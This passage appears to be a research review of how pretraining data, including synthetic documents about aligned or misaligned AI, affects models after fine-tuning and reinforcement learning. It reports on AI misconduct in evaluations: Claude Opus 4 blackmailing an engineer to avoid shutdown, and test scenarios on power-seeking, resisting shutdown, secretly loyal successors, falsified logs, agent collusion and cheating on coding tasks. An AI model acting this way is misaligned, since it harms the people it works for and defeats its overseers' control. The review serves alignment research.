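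Both models settled on the format with more pretraining examples. Four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 amount to 7.2 million examples, fewer than TinyGSM's 12.3 million, and that model settled on TinyGSM. Eight passes amount to 14.4 million, and that model settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Neither initial frequency nor accuracy explains both results, because in both models OpenMathInstruct1 was the most common format at the start and TinyGSM was the most accurate. But the amount of data is not a general rule either, because models of the same size pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 settled on TinyGSM, even though OpenMathInstruct2 is larger.

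A count of a base model's outputs can therefore miss something that affects how the model responds to training. There are at least two possible explanations. The two models may have differed in which questions they could answer in each format, which the shares of each format don't show but more thorough sampling would have revealed. Alternatively, the extra passes may have changed the weights so that answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format improved faster during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues did not test either explanation. The second would fit the finding by Mao and colleagues that two checkpoints trained on identical answers and rewards improved by different amounts. Under either explanation, two base models could misbehave equally often before reinforcement learning and still differ a great deal afterwards.

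### Comparing the mixture with the KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues also tried KL coefficients of 0 and 0.01 in place of the default 0.001. Removing the penalty made little difference. With the coefficient at 0.01, the three-dataset model still preferred the TinyGSM format but kept giving some answers in ordinary language. It was about as accurate on single answers as with the default, and its accuracy with 64 attempts no longer fell. In these runs, the pretraining mixture affected which format the model came to prefer, and the coefficient affected how much it still used the others.

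But the comparison is uneven because even the largest coefficient, β = 0.01, was small. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the theoretical optimum at that setting multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰ (ignoring any rescaling of the rewards during training). All three settings therefore allowed strong optimization, whereas a much larger coefficient would have kept the model close to its original mixture. The published results at 0.01 also come only from mixtures where TinyGSM won, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have changed the outcome for the model with eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1.

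The training algorithm also affected how completely one format took over. After four and eight passes, the same formats won under GRPO as under PPO, but GRPO was less stable. In one GRPO run, the model seemed to be settling on ordinary language before it switched to TinyGSM. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 did not preserve the losing formats under GRPO, perhaps because the software applied the penalty differently.

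Expert iteration produced only a mild shift towards one format. In each round of this method, the latest model generates 64 answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tune the original base model on the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that restarting from the base model explains the milder shift. Expert iteration also improved accuracy less than PPO did. Starting from a model pretrained on eight passes through TinyGSM, PPO reached almost 60 percent on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45 percent.

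On harder problems, the choice of pretraining data mattered more than reinforcement learning. PPO on the grade-school questions raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with TinyGSM alone from 4.8 to 9.6 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A model also pretrained with OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 33.4 to 43.6 percent. A large advantage is unsurprising because OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems modelled on the same competition collection, but reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing data.

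### The winner also depends on the size of the model

Larger models pretrained on the same data settled on different formats.

| Question-and-answer data in pretraining | Winner at 150 million parameters | Winner at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM and both OpenMathInstruct sets | TinyGSM | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
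| TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Not reported |

In the first row, the larger model used ordinary language less than any other format before reinforcement learning, and its answers in that format were less accurate than its TinyGSM answers. Ordinary language still became its dominant format, and it finished with higher accuracy than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in words, while a small one relies on simple code.

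Gao and colleagues suggested that a larger model might be only a more accurate version of the same prior. In *Echo Chamber*, the larger model responded differently to the same training, so a prior depends on the network as well as its data. The effects of pretraining data measured on small models may therefore change at larger sizes.

### Reinforcement learning at successive pretraining checkpoints

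Stopping pretraining at different times also varies the starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied the same GRPO recipe, with β at 0.001, to checkpoints along the way. At the checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint onwards, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

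This is a looser test of the prior because later checkpoints are more capable in general. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. Bansal and colleagues pretrained one model with 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text, and another with four times as many parameters on the original text. The larger model started out better at competition problems but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original model did, while the model with extra mathematics gained substantially more.

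Results from Mao and colleagues also suggest that the type of pretraining text matters. They rewarded an OLMo-2 model for correct answers to synthetic arithmetic problems after it had been pretrained on 34 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and it improved by just 0.4 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues' model improved by about 16 points after far less pretraining, but about a fifth of its pretraining text was high-quality mathematics. The two studies used different models, problems and amounts of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

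The two studies that pretrained their own models found different effects on variety. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model increased the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. The share fell only when supervised fine-tuning came first, and the drop was small. They think it fell because the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning. That could also explain the loss of variety in *Echo Chamber*, where the question-and-answer datasets in pretraining included solutions derived from GSM8K's training questions.

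Chance also affected the results. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the published accuracies come from the successful ones. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical training rewards, but only one became much better at the test questions. Outcomes can therefore vary even with the same prior, reward and penalty, which is a reason for caution about the contrast between four and eight passes in *Echo Chamber*. The contrast also appeared with GRPO, but those runs started from the same two pretrained models, so repeating the pretraining would be a stronger check.

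### Random rewards help some models and not others

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, compared existing model families using the same reward and training recipe for each. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and tried several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. One randomly gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding a particular set of wrong answers added 24.1, and random rewards added 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards.

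No version of the reward-based theory predicts a gain from rewards assigned by coin toss. Every answer has an expected reward of one half, so with any KL penalty the optimum is the reference model, and without one no model is better than another. Yet Qwen's behaviour changed considerably in these runs, even though they involved no optimization as measured by the gain in proxy reward.

Shao and colleagues proposed that the change came from GRPO's limit on each update, which PPO also has. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains the token's rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Random updates would otherwise cancel out on average, but this asymmetry favours what the model already tends to do.

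For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing Python code, which it did in 65 percent of its answers although it could not run the code. It was right 61 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. An instruction-tuned OLMo model used code in 98 percent of its answers, but was right only 21 percent of the time with it and 40 percent without, so strengthening the same habit would not help that model. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though some runs still improved.

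### Did Qwen remember the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. The researchers then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards produced unstable results and no reliable gain. On this account, random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

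The starting score is also in dispute. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much better without the chat template, the standard formatting around a question, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argued that several reinforcement learning papers had used baselines that were too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4 and 64.3 percent. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

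Memorization probably isn't the whole explanation, because random rewards could also help a model on problems it had never seen. Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2 checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. At the first midtraining checkpoint, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs succeeded. The effect was erratic, and at some later checkpoints random rewards lowered average accuracy.

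*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the contamination account, because its own training datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This does not rule out leaked test problems, Wu and colleagues' main concern. The paper instead attributes the gains to the model's strength, and argues that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain them. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits.

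The rival explanations all rely on something the model had before reinforcement learning, whether a habit of writing code, memorized problems or general mathematical ability, so they support the claim that pretraining influences how a model responds to a reward. But Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in much more than one feature of their data, so *Spurious Rewards* cannot identify which feature matters, and *Echo Chamber* is better evidence on that question.

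### From answer formats to values

*Echo Chamber* varies both the pretraining data and the KL coefficient, which is close to the two-factor experiment needed to separate prior anchoring from weak optimization. Differences between the base models lasted through training even without a KL penalty. This is evidence against the idea that strong optimization erases what pretraining contributed.

But the results don't support the simplest version of prior anchoring, in which a mostly benign model stays mostly benign. A format used in 28 percent of answers before reinforcement learning was used in almost all of them afterward. If an undesirable behaviour started at 28 percent and helped a model earn reward, reinforcement learning might amplify it in the same way. Pretraining could then determine which behaviours reinforcement learning can amplify without ensuring that the most common one stays the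 most common.

*Echo Chamber* also used an accurate reward. A program checked each answer, so the models had little opportunity to exploit the kind of errors that human raters share. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a model can be optimized against a faulty reward before its outputs get worse, which is central to the weak-optimization explanation. The model with eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 did badly under a sound reward, so a poor outcome does not always mean that training exploited a flawed reward.

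Answer formats also differ from values in that a program can recognize a format from a function name or a tag, and a correct answer in any format earned full reward. Human feedback often favours one kind of conduct over another, and a value such as honesty has to hold across many subjects and situations. The closest parallel is when raters cannot tell two motives apart, for example when a model could give the same helpful answer out of concern for the user or a desire for approval. Feedback on that answer would not favour either motive, so pretraining might influence which one training strengthens. Testing this requires pretraining data that differs in the conduct or motives it describes, such as documents about how AI systems behave.

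## The same post-training on models pretrained on different writing about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the writing about AI in language models' pretraining data, gave all the models the same post-training, and measured how often each one chose a harmful action. Alex Turner had called for this kind of experiment out of concern about stories of rebellious machines. A base model that has to answer as an AI assistant may imitate the AI systems described in its pretraining data, and the prior-anchoring explanation predicts that it will still do so after post-training.

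*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that feedback can work better during pretraining than after it. The researchers used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of the training text and put a good or bad marker in front of it. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on all the sentences, but always started it with the good marker when it generated text. The average toxicity of its text was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. In a similar test of how much personal information models revealed, they scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. The later stage in these comparisons was supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty,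 but left it out because its results were not competitive.

### Four models and a two-choice test

Tice and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, including multiple-choice questions that taught the models the format of the later test. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

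- The unfiltered model read ordinary text.
- The filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed most writing about AI. The list caught any document that named an AI company or a villain such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, and repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- The misaligned-document model read ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
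- The aligned-document model read ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a good one.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

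Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions, based on essays, podcasts and blog posts about AI safety. For each of these questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. The documents included mock research papers, news reports and film summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

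| Base model | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that no document covered. The misaligned documents added 6 points on the matching questions and none on the others.

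Rates near 50 percent are hard to interpret. The researchers showed every question with its options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50 percent. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its place in the order, which pulls its rate towards 50. Its 45 percent may reflect confusion as much as a leaning towards misaligned behaviour.

The models differed much less in ability. After post-training, their average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged from 45 to 49 percent, with the unfiltered model highest and the aligned-document model lowest. This makes them better suited to testing the prior than models of different sizes or families.

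### After identical post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained each model with the recipe from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, but left out the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations and then applied DPO with about 260,000 preference pairs. The table shows the results on the questions with matching documents, when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the question) told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The odds are the number of misaligned answers per aligned answer.

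| Model | Before post-training | After | Odds of a misaligned answer divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% | 1.6 |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% | 1.2 |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 21% | 3.9 |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 9% | 1.0 |

The aligned-document model kept most of its advantage after post-training. Its odds of giving a misaligned answer were an eighth of the unfiltered model's before post-training and a fifth afterwards. Without a system prompt, 13 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 35 percent of the unfiltered model's. Filtering had a weaker lasting effect, as the filtered model's advantage shrank from 14 percentage points to 6.

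The misaligned-document model is harder to explain. It was slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training and clearly better afterward, under all four system prompts and on both sets of questions. On the questions without matching documents, 15 percent of its answers were misaligned after post-training, compared with 31 percent of the unfiltered model's. If post-training only reweighted each model's prior, two models with nearly the same prior should have ended up nearly the same.

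Part of the difference could be an effect of averaging, because two models that start with the same average rate of misaligned answers can respond differently to the same post-training. A model that is undecided on every question will change many answers after a little post-training, while a model that firmly prefers the misaligned option on some questions and firmly rejects it on others will change few. The published averages cannot show whether this happened.

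### Why harmful text might make a model easier to correct

Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied toxic language. A language model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If a concept is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so that suppressing it also disturbs them. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction, which training can suppress with less effect on other concepts.

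Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first studied it in a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers made these patterns more common, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

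They then pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of each model's training data. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained on none.

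As expected, the 4chan posts made the base models more toxic. On prompts from the Toxigen dataset, an automatic rater gave the clean model's text an average toxicity score of 41 out of 100, compared with 50 for the model pretrained with 10 percent 4chan text. After post-training, the model with 4chan text was less toxic than the clean one.

| Share of 4chan text | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
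|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Fine-tuning left all the models at nearly the same level of toxicity, and almost all of the difference between them appeared during DPO. On a second set of prompts, DPO reduced toxicity to 13 for the model pretrained on 10 percent 4chan text and to 30 for the clean model.

The effect was also large when Li and colleagues skipped post-training and instead steered the models, shifting some of their activations away from the toxic direction as the models generated text. Weak steering reduced the Toxigen score to 16 for the model pretrained with 10 percent 4chan text and to 36 for the one pretrained without any. Steering worked best at 10 percent, and the benefit shrank at higher shares.

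If the entanglement account is right, the strongest steering should have done less damage to the model with the more distinct concept of toxicity. Instead, it impaired that model's prediction of ordinary text more than the clean model's (a loss of 3.23 against 2.88, where lower is better). But it also removed far more toxicity from that model, so these losses don't compare the two models at the same level of toxicity reduction.

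These experiments count against the simplest form of prior anchoring more clearly than those of Tice and colleagues do, because the toxic base model started out plainly worse and ended up plainly better. So a base model's rate of misbehavior is not enough to predict how the finished assistant will behave, just as the initial mix of answer formats in *Echo Chamber* did not predict which format would come to dominate. Pretraining mattered in both cases, but not by keeping the finished model close to the base model's usual behavior.

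It is unclear whether the same mechanism operated in the misaligned-document model. Its synthetic documents described both the aligned and misaligned options, which could have sharpened the distinction between them. But they made up only 1 percent of the text, and they described bad conduct, whereas 4chan posts are examples of it. The model's misalignment rate had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, long before post-training, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that drop.

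### When the documents came late

Tice and colleagues also trained models with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after it. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of these documents, less than a tenth of what the main models used. The rates below are again for questions with matching documents, and the post-training rates were measured with the same system prompt.

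| Documents and when the model read them | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned, final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned, final stage only | 1% | 9% |

Documents added late in pretraining changed the base models more than documents spread throughout it. After post-training, the models given late misaligned documents did worse than the unfiltered model, which scored 34 percent. Prior anchoring predicts this result, and the base models that produced it clearly preferred the misaligned option, unlike the main misaligned-document model.

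The late results conflict less with the early one than they seem to. Post-training divided the odds of a misaligned answer by 2.8 and 3.7 in the two late models, close to the 3.9 for the model that read misaligned documents throughout, and well above the 1.6 for the unfiltered model. All three models with misaligned documents may therefore have been easier to correct, consistent with Li and colleagues' account, but the late ones started with higher odds of a misaligned answer.

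A simpler explanation for the late models is that post-training pulls extreme models towards the middle. Post-training raised the misalignment rate of the model given aligned documents in the final stage from 1 to 9 percent. But a pull towards the middle cannot explain why the main misaligned-document model improved so much more than the unfiltered one, since both started near 50 percent.

Adding aligned documents in a short final stage worked as well as adding them throughout when the system prompt was present (9 percent for both), and nearly as well without it (15 percent versus 13 percent). A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

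### What the experiment held fixed

The strength of optimization can be matched in several ways. Tice and colleagues matched the post-training data, the number of steps and the KL coefficient, but not the KL divergence that each model reached or its gain in reward. Their experiment therefore shows what a change in pretraining does under a fixed post-training recipe. It cannot show whether the models would still differ if post-training had moved each of them equally far.

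Equal KL coefficients also mean less here than in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning came first and has no KL penalty. In the *Olmo 3* recipe, the reference model for DPO is the model at the start of that stage, which had already trained on more than 2 million conversations. The penalty therefore applied to each model's distance from its own fine-tuned version, not from its base model.

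The penalty coefficient was 5. The *Olmo 3* recipe divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so for a 250-token answer, a coefficient of 5 corresponds to 0.02 in ordinary DPO. That is within the range of 0.005 to 0.1 that Liu and colleagues tried for DPO.

Tice and colleagues used the same coefficient and learning rate, but they list the method in their settings only as DPO. If their version did not divide by length, the penalty on such an answer would have been 250 times as strong. DPO would then have changed the models much less, and it would be less surprising that differences from pretraining survived.

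The experiment varies the prior but not the strength of post-training, so it cannot compare the two explanations. It also leaves out the optimization of a faulty reward, which is the problem the weak-optimization explanation addresses. There was no reward model to exploit, and nothing suggests that the preference data favoured the misaligned answers in the test. The results are good evidence that pretraining text can affect a finished model's answers, but they do not show how well a benign prior would hold up under stronger optimization of a faulty reward.

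### Training the finished models further

Two more experiments bear on how durable the differences are. In one, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, unrelated to safety. Earlier research had suggested that such training might make models revert to habits from pretraining, but each model stayed near the misalignment rate it had after post-training. The aligned-document model therefore kept its low rate, but there was no sign of a pretrained prior pulling the others back towards their old behaviour.

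In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on ordinary requests paired with subtly harmful answers, such as bad medical advice or encouragement to take financial risks. Earlier work had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently reduced it. For example, an aligned-document model trained on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

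The aligned documents had therefore changed the model's default answers without making it resistant to training on bad examples. This counts against a strong version of prior anchoring, in which a good enough starting point protects a model from later mistakes in its feedback. However, every answer in the harmful data was bad, whereas ordinary human feedback is mostly sound.

### Do the answers predict conduct?

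A model that picks the right letter in a two-choice question may still behave badly when it has to act. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that 6.9-billion-parameter models cannot carry out the long tasks that a more realistic test would need. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when prompted to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily identify the intended answers, and a low rate may only mean that a model has learned what people expect an AI assistant to choose.

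Some evidence suggests that the test measures more than this. The models that had learned from harmful advice gave bad answers to open questions and also chose the misaligned option much more often. But this link has been shown only for that kind of damage, and in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* the gap that these documents produced on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to chat and agent tests of a larger model.

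The documents also closely resemble the test because the researchers generated them from its questions. The aligned-document model was therefore trained on thousands of accounts of an AI making the right choice in almost the same situation. The textbook questions rule out simple memorization of answers, but they have the same format as the other questions, came from the same question-writing model and cover similar risks.

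Other kinds of text about good AI systems reduced misalignment far less than the documents based on the test questions. One midtraining mixture, for example, contained 881 million tokens of well-known stories rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. Tice and colleagues think that stories may spend too many words on plot and scenery, but they accept that the main reason may be the other documents' similarity to the test. On a personality questionnaire, training on the aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training then removed most of the differences between models.

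Each pretraining version was run only once, at about $35,000 per model. The published error bars reflect variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. The missing variation matters little for the 25-point gap between the aligned-document and unfiltered models, but more for the 6 points that remained from filtering.

The most direct objection to prior anchoring is that differences from pretraining may have lasted because post-training barely addressed the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mainly taught models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, whereas the test covered deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Data aimed at these risks might have brought all four models to a similarly low rate.

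Results from other models make this plausible. Under the same system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave 8 percent misaligned answers and OLMo 3 gave 13 percent, although neither was trained on any of the synthetic documents. Both are more capable than Tice and colleagues' models and had different pretraining, so post-training may not be the only reason for their low rates. But a model evidently does not need specially written documents about good AI systems to do well on this test.

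## Whether curated documents still matter after large-scale reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning in their post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI published a preliminary test of whether the Tice group's documents still affect a larger model after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The effect lasted on questions like those the documents came from, but mostly did not extend to chat or agentic tasks. Two months later, Anthropic reported that other documents about well-behaved AI had made Claude models less likely to blackmail people, and that this benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

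### Three versions of one model

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions of it. It trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses a good action, and the second on the same number in which an AI chooses a harmful one. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

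The pipeline imitated OpenAI's production training but left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The three versions did about equally well on science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behavior.

OpenAI then tested the model's behavior on tasks that were progressively less similar to the documents. The most similar were Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions. Seven chat tests came next. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to lead models to deceive, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail a person who threatened to replace it. In the least similar tests, the model worked as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

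| Test | Aligned or misaligned documents better? | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with matching documents | Aligned | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Textbook questions | Aligned, by less | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Blackmail | Aligned | Both clearly better |
| Concern for human well-being | Misaligned | Both clearly better |
| Five other chat tests | Little difference | Both the same or better |
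| Agent tests, averaged | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gaps on the two-choice questions were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models, but all three versions also chose the aligned option much more often, and high scores compress differences. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, 21 percent of answers were misaligned after training on misaligned documents and 9 percent after training on aligned ones. If a more capable model had a tenth of those odds, the rates would be 2.6 and 1.0 percent. The gap would fall from 12 points to less than 2, even though the documents changed the odds by the same factor.

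On these questions, scores for the aligned-document and no-document versions stayed level or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while the misaligned-document version improved at first and then got worse. The gap therefore also didn't shrink steadily.

### When documents about misbehaving AI help

The version trained on misaligned documents did best on the test of concern for human well-being, which covers difficult trade-offs and long-term consequences in twelve fields, including health, engineering and law. Results on the agent tests were also mixed. The aligned-document version did best on tests of falsified logs and collusion between agents, but worst on one about checking a long document.

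OpenAI had no good explanation for these reversals. It tentatively hypothesizes that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then needs fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan text.

The hypothesis has a gap, because this reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and did not directly train good behaviour. Even so, scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. Better reasoning may help a model work out which answer would be considerate, or what a test measures. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents could have made the models better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved. Many of the documents are about AI safety, and one is a mock news report on researchers who watch whether an AI reports a security flaw.

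The third version, which had no documents, had no extra training in their place, so any benefit common to both kinds of document might come from training on 340 million more tokens of text on any subject. There was only one run of each version, and with so many tests, a few reversals could easily occur by chance.

### Anthropic's documents about how Claude should behave

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a known failure. In a fictional scenario, Claude models read a company's email, learned that an engineer was about to shut them down, and had evidence that the engineer was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer to try to prevent the shutdown in up to 96 percent of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*.

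Either post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it had failed to correct behaviour that came from the pretrained model. Kutasov and colleagues favour the second explanation. Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely chat and included no examples of tool use. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

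To change these expectations, they trained base models on text that Claude had written about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Some of the text imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The rest was fiction about AI that acts as the constitution asks. None of the stories targeted blackmail. They then gave each model a short round of supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat transcripts.

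Training on just 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. A much larger mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, about as much text as OpenAI used.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good conduct. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptations very like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to 3 percent. In another dataset, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on the advice did better in a broader automated audit. The researchers conclude that models need to learn why an action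 is right. This can't fully account for the difference from OpenAI's experiment, whose documents also gave the AI's reasons.

### Whether the improvement lasted

Kutasov and colleagues then prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line:

- one with ordinary fine-tuning and no documents;
- one with the constitution documents and the same fine-tuning;
- one with the documents and high-quality fine-tuning on harmlessness;
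- one with the documents and fine-tuning on questions about the model's values.

All four versions went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. Those that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, on the blackmail tests and related scenarios, questions about the constitution, and the automated audit. Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also had different fine-tuning.

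### Why the two studies disagree

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Invented AI systems facing choices like those in the test | Claude's constitution, and stories of AI acting on it |
| Comparison | Aligned, misaligned or no documents | Documents or no documents |
| Reinforcement learning rewarded | Correct answers | Harmless behaviour |
| Pipeline | Imitation of production training | Harmlessness environments only |
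| Main tests | Two-choice questions, chat and agent tests | Blackmail and similar scenarios, constitution questions, an audit |

The reward is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents, so it tested whether the documents add to the benefit of safety training. OpenAI instead tested whether the documents' benefit survives training that has nothing to do with safety.

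The log-odds formula predicts that the documents' effect will last in both cases, because a harmlessness reward helps both models equally and a reward for correct mathematics doesn't make either behave better. If OpenAI's training did erase differences in behaviour, training on one kind of task must have changed behaviour on another.

Neither experiment used a reward that favoured bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded, and later work supports their caution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that training a model on a constitution slowed its learning of some rewarded misbehaviour but did not prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 200 million tokens of documents that presented cheating on tasks as compatible with good values. It reports that these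 documents did not stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more broadly.

The documents differed in origin as well as content. OpenAI used an existing dataset once, while Kutasov and colleagues say that repeatedly revising their data was one of the most important parts of their work. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* suggests how much revision can matter. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's good traits, then applied supervised fine-tuning. For many weeks they got no positive results, and early versions of the model could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After the researchers changed the data and method, the documents improved behaviour on most of the tests that differed from the training data.

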